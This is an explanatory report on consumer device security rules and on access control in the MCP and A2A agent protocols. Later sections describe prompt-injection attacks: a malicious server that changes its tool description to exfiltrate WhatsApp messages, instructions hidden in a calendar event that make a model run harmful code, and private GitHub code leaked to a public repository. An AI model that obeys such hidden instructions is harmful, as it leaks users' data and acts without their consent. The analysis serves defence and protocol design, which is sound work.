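The other two duties require a manufacturer to publish information. It must provide a contact for reporting security problems and state when the person reporting one will get an acknowledgement and progress updates. It must also publish the date until which it will supply security updates. The law sets no minimum period, so a manufacturer could choose a very short one, but it cannot shorten the period after publishing it. The date must be as prominent on the manufacturer's own website as the main description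 of the product.

The UK's PSTI Act does not require independent testing. According to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*, the manufacturer declares its own compliance in a statement that accompanies the product, and products that already meet EN 303 645 are presumed to comply. Retailers must check that the statement exists, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act comes into effect*. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it.

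### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union went further. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network, a scope that McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* calls broad. The Act requires manufacturers to sell products with a secure default configuration, so it is the closest of these measures to a general rule about safety defaults. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product's expected use is shorter. Matter sets no such period, so a company selling Matter locks in Europe will have to commit to more support than Matter certification requires.

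The Act also requires manufacturers to protect stored data, for example by encrypting it. A smart plug that keeps its private key in readable form, like the one Nino and colleagues opened, would be hard to defend under that rule.

A product's risk category determines who checks it. Losty and Mandalari describe the kinds of assessment, and the Act's annexes list the products in the top three categories.

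| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Smart bulb, smart plug | Manufacturer |
| Important, Class I | Smart lock, security camera, baby monitor, home router | Manufacturer if it applies recognised European standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, Class II | Firewall | Outside body |
| Critical | Smart-meter gateway | Outside body, under the strictest rules |

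Most household devices will therefore go on sale with only the manufacturer's own assurance that they meet the rules. Even a smart lock can avoid outside assessment if its maker follows the right standards, whereas a Matter light bulb has to pass a laboratory test.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of it applies only from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the Irish government's cyber security centre (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, followed by a fuller notification. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) notes that companies had previously shared such information mainly through voluntary arrangements.

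Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act unless someone substantially modifies them after that date, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The Act's reporting duty still applies to these older products, even after the manufacturer stops supporting them. But manufacturers need not search old products for flaws, so whether they must report a flaw depends on whether they know about it.

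### The American label

The United States chose a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted it in March 2024 because criminals were increasingly exploiting common flaws in connected products (FCC, 2024). A qualifying product would carry the mark and a QR code that links to a public registry with more detailed security information (FCC, *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things*, 2024). The scheme covers wireless consumer products but not cars or regulated medical devices.

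Private administrators run the scheme under the FCC's control, and a lead administrator recommends standards and tests. The FCC first chose UL Solutions, a testing company, as lead administrator, then paused the programme in June 2025 over the company's links to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former senior cybersecurity adviser to President Biden, objected that the FCC could simply require UL to test outside China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026). UL withdrew in December 2025. The FCC named the ioXt Alliance as the replacement on 13 April 2026 and said it would not fund the work, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026).

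No product carries the FCC's Cyber Trust Mark yet. The law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* reported on 30 October 2026 that the security controls, the tests and the registry all still had to be worked out. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, wants labels on products in 2027.

The FCC is asking for comments, until 23 December, on how long a certification should last. According to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), a stakeholder committee proposed five years and argued that a shorter period would burden manufacturers. The FCC's own bureau prefers three years and warned that five risked "potentially leaving consumers with outdated cybersecurity protections". Either limit would be stricter than Matter's certificate, which lasts for the product's lifetime.

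Wiley also notes that legal risk could discourage manufacturers from joining. The FCC declined to shield participants from lawsuits, so customers could sue a company over the security claim it makes by displaying the mark.

### How the consortia answered

The Connectivity Standards Alliance launched its Product Security programme in March 2024. The specification draws on the American, Singaporean and European baselines, so manufacturers can prepare once for several governments' requirements. Unlike Matter, it covers the device itself as well as its connections, and bars shared default passwords. Manufacturers submit evidence to an authorised laboratory, and products that pass can carry a Product Security Verified mark.

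A consortium's mark saves manufacturers less work if governments do not accept it. In December 2025 Britain amended its regulations to recognise two foreign government-backed labels, Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme and the first level of Japan's JC-STAR. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, products that follow harmonised European standards are presumed to conform, but a consortium's mark does not create that presumption by itself. Recognition by the United States would be premature because the FCC has not settled what its own mark requires.

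Governments are trying to align their schemes. On 4 November 2026 the European Commission took part in a conference of the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026) lists the Commission alongside 11 countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Singapore but not the United States.

The American programme has nevertheless given an industry body a larger role than either Britain or the EU has. Its new lead administrator, the ioXt Alliance, is a non-profit that already certified connected products and will lead work on recommending further standards and tests. Other consortia are preparing their members for the result. In *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*, a question-and-answer article for the Z-Wave Alliance, Collins (2026) discussed the certification requirements with ioXt.

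### Whether the rules changed any defaults

Britain's law has been in force longest, but its first official review isn't due until April 2029. OPSS's published list of enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 has headings for construction products and product safety but none for device security. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because a regulator can correct a company without formal action, but it means the list doesn't show how often manufacturers break the password rule.

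A convincing test of the law would compare the same kinds of device bought before and after April 2024, in Britain and in a country without such a law. Even that comparison could mislead, because many manufacturers sell one design worldwide and may have changed it earlier for California or a retailer. Measurement is also harder because manufacturers declare their own compliance and the regulator receives no laboratory results from which to count failures.

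The evidence about certification rules is better but mixed. The Wi-Fi Alliance's revised PIN rule led Technicolor to promise safer routers, but most of the Z-Wave products that Tierney counted still lacked S2 after it became compulsory. A legal duty that no outside body checks could easily do worse.

### Should the minimum come from law?

Those who want legislation argue that a careful manufacturer that spends more on security may lose sales to a maker of unbranded cameras that no consortium can reach, whereas a ban applies to both. The people Mirai's operators attacked had not bought the cameras, so a label on the box would not have given them any influence over the manufacturer. The American programme also shows how little a voluntary scheme can achieve in more than three years, although the FCC's dispute with UL caused much of the delay and could also have stalled a compulsory one.

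The argument against relying on law is that it is slow and locks in old practice. Britain's password rule took effect seven and a half years after the attack on Dyn, and the main European duties will start more than eleven years after it. The Wi-Fi Alliance changed its PIN rules within five weeks. The British regulations still refer to the 2020 edition of EN 303 645, although ETSI has since revised it. Certification has a related weakness. Zorz (2026) argues in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that a certificate covers what was evaluated, in a particular version and configuration, and doesn't establish that the product is secure today.

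The objection about speed is strong for technical details, such as how many wrong PINs a router should allow, but much weaker for a rule like the ban on shared passwords, which is unlikely to become bad advice. Legislators can also write rules that allow for changes in technology and practice. The British regulations forbid any password that is guessable by the standards of "good industry practice", and the European Act states general aims and leaves the detail to standards that are easier to revise.

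How quickly a consortium acts also depends on whether its members want the change. The Wi-Fi Alliance acted after a public attack on its members' routers, whereas the UPnP Forum kept router logins optional for years.

### AI agent software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act has no category for AI agents, but its definition of a product includes software, components sold separately, and remote processing by the manufacturer that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A company that commercially supplies a desktop AI application in the EU, or a tool server that customers install, therefore appears to have duties under the Act, including a secure default configuration from December 2027. The Act applies less clearly to a tool server that exists only as an online service, unless it provides the remote processing for the company's own product. A hobbyist who publishes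 a free server outside any commercial activity falls outside the Act. The annexes list a similar product, the general-purpose virtual assistant for smart homes, in Class I with door locks and cameras.

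## AI agents get a tool protocol without access control, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024. Two of its engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, had started work on it that July. Soria Parra recalled his frustration at copying text back and forth between the Claude desktop app and a code editor in Latent Space's podcast interview *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025).

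Any company that wanted to fix this had to build a separate connector for each pair of products. Ten AI applications and 100 services, for instance, could need 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and service needs only one, or 110 in all. The two engineers took the idea from the Language Server Protocol, which had solved the same problem for code editors and programming languages.

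Like Matter, MCP had no existing products to cut off when it started, so Anthropic could have required access checks from the first day, but the first version had none.

### What a host and a server send each other

Anthropic released the specification with software libraries and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other services, according to its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. In the first working version, the Claude desktop app started each server as a separate program on the user's computer and exchanged messages with it through the operating system's standard input and output, as software developer Simon Willison (2024) explained the same day.

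The messages follow a simple format called JSON-RPC. Every request has an ID and the name of a method, and the response repeats the ID. In the specification's example, a client sends the request `tools/list` to a weather server. The server replies with the tool name `get_weather`, the description "Get current weather information for a location" and the one input the tool requires, a text location. Once the model picks the tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the location "New York". The server returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions, and a flag showing that no error occurred.

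Neither request has a field for the user's identity or for whether the user agreed to the call.

### Why the first version had no login

"Authentication and authorization are not currently part of the core MCP specification", according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024). The project was considering ways to add them, and in the meantime clients and servers could agree on their own methods.

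Soria Parra explained the omission in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026). The first version was meant for local servers, and people who start a program on their own computer have already given it full access, so a login between the assistant and the program adds little. One of the creators said in the Latent Space interview that with a local server "you can do whatever you want anyway".

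The argument is sound but limited. A login establishes whether a client may use a server, and on a laptop the same person usually controls both. A login also would not have helped against a malicious server, which is probably the greater danger when people download programs from strangers. Soria Parra compared local servers to the code packages that developers download from public registries, which usually run without restrictions.

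But a local program can have access to an account elsewhere. The Slack and GitHub servers that Anthropic released at launch ran on the user's machine and acted on a company's messages and code. The first specification also described a way to reach servers over the web, which the next revision replaced, according to the Model Context Protocol's change list. Claude's desktop app supported only local servers at first, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new open protocol lets AI systems tap into any data source*, but a developer could put a server online without a login and still conform to the specification. The protocol's tools page did state that servers MUST "implement proper access controls", but the protocol offered no common method, so each developer had to devise their own.

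The creators had a more general reason for leaving features out. They told Latent Space that a protocol's designers can easily add a feature later but can hardly ever remove one, because removal breaks existing products. This is good advice for a file format but more doubtful for a login, because requiring one later would break every server published without it. The UPnP Forum had faced the same problem with its routers.

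The second revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 26 March 2025, added authorization based on OAuth, a common web method that lets a user grant an application limited access through a token instead of a password. Later versions extended it, but it was still optional in June 2025, and the protocol's guidance was for local servers to take their credentials from the environment they run in instead.

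### Four months to OpenAI and Google

The assumption that servers would be local did not last long. OpenAI and Google both announced support for MCP within five months of its launch, in the four weeks before the Latent Space interview appeared in April 2025. Matter's partners took almost three years to get from their announcement to a working certification programme.

Microsoft also adopted MCP within the first year. When the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced its formation that December, it listed Microsoft's Copilot and VS Code, a code editor, among the adopters, alongside ChatGPT and Gemini, and counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers. Latent Space's *One Year of MCP* described the protocol as having grown from a "local-only experiment" into the standard for agents.

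MCP spread quickly partly because it was so easy to adopt. Companies could support it without joining a consortium, paying a fee or sending anything to a laboratory, and a hobbyist could publish a server in an afternoon. This openness also meant that only the company whose AI application connected to a server was in a position to protect users if the server was carelessly built.

### Labels that describe a tool

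An AI application needs to know which tools are dangerous to protect its user. The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol therefore added tool annotations, which are labels that a server's developer can attach to each tool. The table is based on *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for one of the protocol's official software libraries.

| Label | What "true" means | Value a client should assume if the developer sets none |
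|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite data as well as add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

A developer can also give the tool a readable title. All four default values are cautious, so a tool with no labels counts as potentially harmful.

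The scheme's weakness is that whoever provides a tool also writes its labels. According to a post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Spahr-Summers raised this during review of the proposal, saying that the information would be useful if a client could trust it, but that it was unclear what a client could do with a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore every label from an untrusted server, even the title.

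The contributors compromised by calling every label a hint, which led to the rule that clients MUST distrust labels from untrusted servers. Otherwise, each client decides how far to rely on a label based on what it can find out about the server's origin. The rule does little to constrain the host's maker, who also decides which servers are trusted. According to the same post, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it, so they would also trust a dishonest server's labels.

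### A file-deletion tool with no labels

Suppose a developer publishes a server with a `delete_file` tool. The developer writes a description and asks for the file's path as input, but leaves out the labels. A user asks an assistant to clear out some old files, and the model chooses this tool.

A host that follows the default values will treat `delete_file` as a tool that changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. The last two assumptions are wrong, because deleting the same file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, and the tool reaches nothing beyond the user's own computer. Both mistakes make the host more cautious. It shows the user which file will be deleted and waits for an answer, and it does not retry a failed call on its own.

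If the developer labels the tool as read-only, through carelessness or to deceive, a host that trusts the server may let it delete the file without asking. The label does not limit what the tool can do. The Model Context Protocol post acknowledges this and recommends real barriers wherever someone needs a guarantee, such as network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment in which a program can reach only what its operator allows).

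Under the cautious values, a weather tool without labels gets the same treatment as `delete_file`, and many servers ship without labels. A strict host would therefore interrupt its users over harmless lookups, and they might learn to click "allow" without reading. Clients vary in how strictly they apply the assumed values, according to the same post. The specification's default is safe, but it protects users only if the host's developer acts on it.

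### Who asks the user

The July 2026 text of the Model Context Protocol still included the sentence "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop", so human approval has never become a requirement (a MUST). Applications SHOULD also show which tools the model can use, signal when it uses one and ask for confirmation. Before a call, clients SHOULD show the user what they are about to send to the server, so that the user can catch private data before it is sent. The same page lets each application choose the form of interaction, and the protocol still cannot enforce consent.

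MCP's creators deliberately left control to applications. They told Latent Space that the application, and through it the user, should be "in full control of absolutely everything" that happens over MCP. They also wanted application makers, who compete on how they present tools, to be able to keep their products distinct. Matter's partners had similarly standardised the connection and left each platform to design its own app.

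By late 2026 three leading products had made different choices. Claude Managed Agents is a service on which developers run agents built with Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, every call to a tool on an MCP server by default pauses the agent until someone approves it, and the agent will wait indefinitely. Anthropic's reason is that a server's owner can add tools later, and these should not run without approval. The service's own built-in tools, including one that executes system commands, run without asking. Because the default depends on who supplied the tool rather than on what it does, the service would ask before an MCP server looked up the weather but would let the built-in command tool delete a folder unprompted.

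According to a guide by the software company Spendesk, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks for confirmation the first time it uses each MCP tool in a session, then allows later calls to that tool without asking until the session ends.

ChatGPT may show an approval card before it acts in a connected app. The user's options range from approving once, to allowing all low-risk actions, to always allowing, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Developer mode is for tools that OpenAI has not selected itself, and OpenAI calls it "powerful but dangerous" in *ChatGPT Developer mode*. When it launched, by default users had to confirm every action that writes data, and ChatGPT treated any tool not labeled read-only as one that writes, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode*. Under OpenAI's current guide, *Developer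 mode*, write actions are available "subject to confirmation settings".

Applied to a request to delete 20 files with the unlabelled `delete_file` tool, these defaults give quite different results.

| Product | Default for an MCP tool | Questions for 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | Ask before every call | 20 |
| Claude Code | Ask at first use in each session | 1 |
| ChatGPT developer mode, as introduced | Ask before every call to a tool not labelled read-only | 20, or 1 if the user tells ChatGPT to remember the answer for the conversation |

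Of the three rules, only ChatGPT's depends on the labels. ChatGPT treats an unlabeled tool as able to make changes, but it accepts a read-only label from any server the developer has connected, so it would run a falsely labeled tool without asking the user first. OpenAI presumably regards connecting a server in developer mode as a decision to trust it.

All three products ask users for approval more than the specification requires, and each company could remove the prompt in its next update without breaking a rule. Organisations can sometimes control the setting. According to Anthropic's help page on connectors, an owner on Claude's plans for companies can mark each action of a connected service as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, and employees cannot override the choice.

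There is a serious case for having agents ask for confirmation less often, since an agent that stops 20 times to ask about 20 files saves its user little work. The Model Context Protocol post describes two camps among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more labels and finer rules.

Anthropic offers developers a middle option in Managed Agents, an automatic check on tool calls that is off by default. The check considers each call, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for, then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. The developer's application cannot overrule a refusal. The check treats only messages sent as the user's as evidence of what the user wants, not text from web pages or tools. Anthropic warns that if a developer passes along strangers' messages as the user's, the check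 may approve a bad call.

### How a tool differs from a light bulb

The Matter standard defines which commands a lock accepts, so a hub's maker knows them before the hub admits the lock. The lock's manufacturer can change its software only through a signed update. An MCP server's developer, by contrast, writes the list of tools and their descriptions in plain language, and can change both at any time after the user approves the server.

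The specification allows the list of tools to change over time. A server that has declared support for change notices SHOULD send one when this happens, but a dishonest server would not. The first version's rules for tools did not require the host to ask the user again after a change.

The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected one AI application to two servers, a legitimate one that could read the user's messages on the messaging service WhatsApp and a malicious one. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it with a harmful one after its second use. The new description led the application to hand over the user's messages without notifying the user or asking for approval. The malicious server did not need access to WhatsApp because the application already had it.

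The July 2026 revision forbids a server from changing its list of tools as a side effect of earlier requests. That rule appears to cover this trick, but an attacker has no reason to follow it. A host could protect its user better by storing the tool descriptions the user approved and asking again when one of them changes.

The WhatsApp attack worked because a model reads a tool's description, like the results a tool returns, as part of its instructions. This is the other large difference from a home device, since a bulb's "on" report cannot make the hub unlock the front door. A language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one body of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts come from someone authorized to instruct it. Hiding instructions in material that a model will read is known as prompt injection. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* gives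 a web page as an example of where an attacker might hide them.

The Model Context Protocol post describes a demonstration in which an attacker put instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. A calendar server passed the text to the model, which then used a separate tool to run harmful code on the user's computer. Neither server had to be malicious. The NSA also warns of longer chains, in which one agent's output, including the hidden instruction, becomes another agent's input.

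Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out. An email search tool is fairly harmless unless the session can also send information out, which makes the tool a serious risk. The home networks had a milder version of this problem, since one badly paired Zigbee lamp could expose the key that protected the door lock. But two well-made agent tools can be unsafe together, so a laboratory that tested each server separately would miss the danger.

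The harm a hidden instruction can do depends on what the agent is allowed to access. The NSA's other case concerns GitHub, where developers store code in public or private repositories. The user gave the GitHub server general permission to act on their behalf, which could cover all their repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private code and publish it in a public repository without the user's knowledge. Requiring a login would not have prevented this, because the user had authorized the access. Granting permission for only one repository would have limited the loss.

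Soria Parra accepts that MCP makes the problem worse but attributes most of it to language models. He told Stack Overflow that the web's protocol doesn't identify trustworthy sites either. The comparison is only partly fair, because a web browser normally stops one site from reading another's data, whereas a host may put text from every connected server into the same prompt. Soria Parra also described early work on stricter rules, such as one that an application handling health records should connect only to the server that supplies them. Such a rule resembles the browser's separation of sites, and the host would again have to enforce it.

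Labels could help here if the host used them to track a whole session. Once the agent has read untrusted text, the host could require approval for any tool that can send data out. GitHub and OpenAI drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. In March 2026, a year after the first labels appeared, it was one of five such proposals still open.

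### Agents that hand work to other agents

In April 2025, while OpenAI and Google were adopting MCP, Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a second protocol that it presented as complementary to MCP. MCP connects an agent to tools, and A2A lets one agent delegate a whole task to another. A travel assistant might use MCP to look up flights in a database and A2A to ask a hotel chain's agent to arrange a room.

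An agent that accepts work through A2A publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills and can specify how callers must log in. Google designed A2A for connections between companies, so it could not assume, as Anthropic had, that both programs ran on one person's computer.

A2A did not settle how users give consent, however. An agent that takes on a task does not have to reveal which tools it uses or how it works. A travel assistant can ask its user before it passes a booking to a hotel's agent, but it may never learn that the hotel's agent will charge a card or share a passport number. Whether anyone asks the user at that point depends on the company that runs the hotel's agent, whose software the user never chose or installed.

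## Access control added to agent protocols, 2025 to 2026

MCP, unlike A2A, launched without a standard way for servers to ask callers to log in. This mattered most for servers on the web, where anyone who finds the address can send a request. Between March 2025 and July 2026, the protocol's maintainers published four revisions that dealt with access, but none made login mandatory.

### How an assistant logs in to a tool server

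Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a document in an online workspace. The assistant's client sends the workspace's MCP server a request without a token. The server rejects the request and directs the client to the login service, which checks who users are and issues tokens. The client registers there, receives a client ID that identifies it to the service, and then opens the login page in the user's browser.

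The user logs in and approves the access. The login service sends the browser back to the redirect address, which the client specified, with a one-time code attached. The client exchanges the code for a token, which it includes in every later request.

Whoever controls the redirect address receives the code, so most attacks on this process try to change that address. PKCE stops someone who intercepts the code from using it. The client generates a secret at the start and sends only a value calculated from it, then reveals the secret when it exchanges the code.

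### A login method, then a token for one server

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol took its authorization process from OAuth 2.1. It required clients to use PKCE and recommended automatic registration, in which a client sends its name and redirect address to the login service and gets an ID back without human involvement. The stated reason was that clients cannot know every server in advance, and that registering by hand "would create friction for users".

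In the March text's main example, the MCP server was also the login service, so someone publishing a calendar tool had to write or find code that authenticated users and issued tokens. Parecki (2025), who contributed to the authorization text, writes that the June 2025 revision removed this requirement and let clients look up which login service a server relied on.

The June revision also tied each token to one server. Without this restriction, if a company's payroll server and a stranger's weather server both accepted tokens from the same login service, the weather server could take a token it received from a user and present it to the payroll server. Clients now have to name the server for which they want a token, and each server must reject tokens meant for another. The Model Context Protocol notes that this works "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". If the login service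 ignores the name, the token may not record which server it is for, and the payroll server then cannot check whether the token was meant for it.

### Identifying the client, then the login service

Under automatic registration, the login service relied on clients to identify themselves, so any program could register under the name of a well-known assistant. In November 2025 the maintainers introduced another method, Client ID Metadata Documents. It uses a web address as the client's ID, and the application's maker publishes a short file there with the application's name and permitted redirect addresses. The login service fetches the file, checks that the ID matches, and rejects any redirect address not listed in it. Someone else can still publish such a file, but not at the address of the well-known assistant's maker.

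Parecki (2025), in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec*, wrote that the specification was meant to suit large companies as well as hobbyists. The maintainers recommended the new registration method with a SHOULD and lowered automatic registration from SHOULD to MAY, keeping it for compatibility.

The November text also says that if a server does not state which permissions a request needs, the client SHOULD ask for every permission on the server's published list. The maintainers reasoned that a general-purpose client doesn't know enough to choose, and that the user and login service can decide at the approval page. But if the list covers both reading and deleting files, a client that follows this default will request both. The current text of the Model Context Protocol adds that the list is meant to contain only the permissions that basic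 functions need, and that clients request more when a task requires them.

The July 2026 revision dealt with mix-ups between login services. One assistant may use a dozen servers with a dozen login services, and a dishonest service can try to trick the client into sending it a code from an honest one. The client must now record which service it expects before it opens the browser, then compare this with the name that comes back with the code. It must not use the code if they differ. Login services SHOULD send their name but are not required to. If a service omits its name and has never announced that it sends one, the client continues without the check. The maintainers expect to change this SHOULD to a MUST later.

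Clients must also keep credentials from different login services separate. Automatic registration is now deprecated, although Model Context Protocol (2026) states that it still works and will be removed only in a future version. The protocol's new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so login services can keep offering automatic registration until at least July 2027.

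### Many requirements inside an optional part

Authorization has stayed OPTIONAL in every revision since March 2025, including the July 2026 text, so the requirements above apply only to developers who choose to support it. Those whose servers are on the web SHOULD follow the OAuth rules, but they can use their own method instead.

There is a case for keeping login optional for web servers as well as local programs, since a web server that only looks up the weather has nothing to protect. Compatibility is a weaker reason, because the July revision broke existing clients and servers anyway to make large deployments easier to run. In that revision, the maintainers could also have required a login for web servers that reach private accounts. They would have had to rely on developers to identify those servers, since a client cannot see what a tool connects to.

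### What developers took over when sessions ended

Until July 2026, a web client began with a handshake in which the two sides stated their protocol versions and features. The server could return a session ID for the client to repeat in later requests, and use it to remember information such as the contents of a shopping basket. A company that ran its server on several machines had to route each client back to the machine that knew its session, or share session records across all of them. Descope, which analysed the July 2026 revision from an identity standpoint, attributes the end of sessions to these operational problems rather than to security.

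Every request now carries all the information the protocol needs, so any machine can answer it. If a server has to remember a shopping basket, it creates a handle, such as a basket number, and returns it to the model. The model passes the handle back as an ordinary input on the next call. The maintainers warned in the Model Context Protocol post introducing the change that "the protocol no longer manages that state for you".

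The developer now has to create the handle, decide when it expires, and check on each call that the user behind the token owns the basket. If a developer numbers baskets 1, 2, 3 and forgets that check, one user's agent can open another user's basket by trying the next number. The maintainers found the same problem in their own design and removed a command that listed a client's long-running tasks, because without sessions a server could not safely restrict the list.

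The change does not weaken protection on servers that followed the authorization text, because the text already required a token in every request, even within a session. Servers that checked the token once and then relied on the session ID need new code. The Agentic AI Foundation expects most simple lookup servers to need only modest updates, and recommends a broader review for those that depend on sessions.

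Unlike the session ID, the handle also passes through the language model. The maintainers see this as an advantage because a model can carry a handle from one tool to another. But hidden instructions in a web page could cause a model to reveal a handle or use the wrong one. An ownership check prevents strangers from using a leaked handle, but it does not stop the user's own agent from using the wrong one of the user's handles and, for example, emptying the wrong basket.

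A server can now interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation without holding a connection open. It returns the question with a record of its progress, and the client repeats the call with the answer and the record. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said this would let its tools check with the user before running a query that deletes data. In the maintainers' example, the question is "Delete 3 files?" and the record names the three files in a form that anyone can decode. If a developer's server doesn't check the returned record, it will delete whatever files the record names, even if they have changed since the user was asked.

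### What A2A requires, recommends and leaves out

A2A lets agents keep shared records of a conversation, which raises the question of who owns them. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification in September 2026. They used language models to split the text into 929 statements, then used these to map the 37 states an exchange between agents can be in and the 76 steps between them. They searched the map for attacks that would defeat one of the specification's security goals even if everyone followed every MUST and SHOULD and switched on every optional protection.

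| Protection | Status in A2A 1.0.0 |
|---|---|
| An agent checks that a caller may act on a task | Required |
| An agent signs its card, so that callers can verify who published it | Optional |
| An agent checks that a caller may join an existing conversation | No rule |
| Someone independent verifies the skills on an agent's card | No rule |
| The original user's identity accompanies a task from agent to agent | No rule |

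The researchers found eleven attacks that would work even if every recommendation were compulsory. One exploits the lack of a rule on conversations in A2A, which lets a client start a new task in an existing conversation by supplying its ID. For example, a hotel's agent might keep a traveller's preferences and approvals under a conversation ID. Another customer who learned the ID could start a task there, receive an answer that draws on the traveller's information, and add false information for the agent to use later.

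Another attack exploits chains of agents. For example, a travel assistant passes a booking to a hotel's agent, which passes the payment to a third agent. Each agent can identify only the one that called it. If the payment agent needs a credential, its request travels back up the chain without identifying its source, and the user sees what looks like a request from their own assistant. A malicious agent in the middle could keep the credential and reuse it.

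The skills listed on an agent's card are the publisher's own claims, like the labels on MCP tools. A signature proves who published the card, but not that the agent has those skills. An agent could falsely offer legal review, accept a confidential contract, copy it and return an invented answer without breaking any protocol rule.

The analysis examined the text, not running agents, so a careful developer may already check who owns a conversation. The method also makes mistakes. Over five runs it produced 17 candidate attacks, and its automatic check kept 16. Three of the researchers reviewed these by hand, removed a duplicate, and rejected four that existing rules already prevented. That left 11 of 15, a precision of 73.3 per cent.

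Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6 per cent. F1 combines precision *p* with recall *r*, the share of real gaps that the method found, using the formula 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). With *p* = 0.733, this gives 0.846 only if *r* = 1. They evidently measured recall against the method's own candidates, so the score does not show how many gaps the method missed. The evidence is strongest for the three attacks described here, because Lotfi and colleagues also modelled these formally. In each model, the attack worked under the existing rules and failed once they added their proposed rule. They reported the first two attacks to A2A's maintainers, whose technical committee is working with them on changes.

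### How many tool servers ask for a login

The first large measurement of access control on running MCP servers appeared in May 2026. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one MCP's opening handshake, and 7,973 answered correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of those 7,973 and found one that was not an MCP server.

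| Access to the tools | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No login | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth login | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A fixed key works like a long password that someone copies into the client. It gives users no standard way to log in and approve access, but it is allowed because OAuth is only recommended ("SHOULD") for web servers.

The share of servers without a login overstates the danger, since most of the open servers in the team's random sample were tests or demonstrations. But one was an internal customer database that a company had put online without a login by mistake. Anyone could look up more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

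The count also includes duplicates. The team counted each combination of network address and port as one server, but when it examined 1,118 of them closely, it discarded 387 as redundant, for example because one service ran on several machines. If duplicates are as common among the rest, there are far fewer than 7,973 distinct services, and the share without a login could be higher or lower than 40.55 per cent.

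### Flaws in every server that the team could test

The team next tested how well the OAuth logins worked. It started with the 1,118 servers that offered automatic registration, because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. It removed the 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login, seven that skipped the user's approval, and 573 that it could not test, including 316 with strict company access controls. This left 119 servers.

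All 119 had at least one flaw. The team confirmed 325 in total, after rejecting 54 false alarms from its software.

| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 |
| The login works without PKCE or with a weakened form of it | 81 |
| The approval page does not show the redirect address | 72 |
| An attacker can substitute another redirect address during login | 28 |
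| The login service accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| The server requires PKCE but omits it when logging in to an outside service | 12 |
| An attacker can alter the record of where to send the code | 7 |
| A code works more than once | 6 |
| The protection against forged logins is weak | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the reported total, and the study does not explain the difference.

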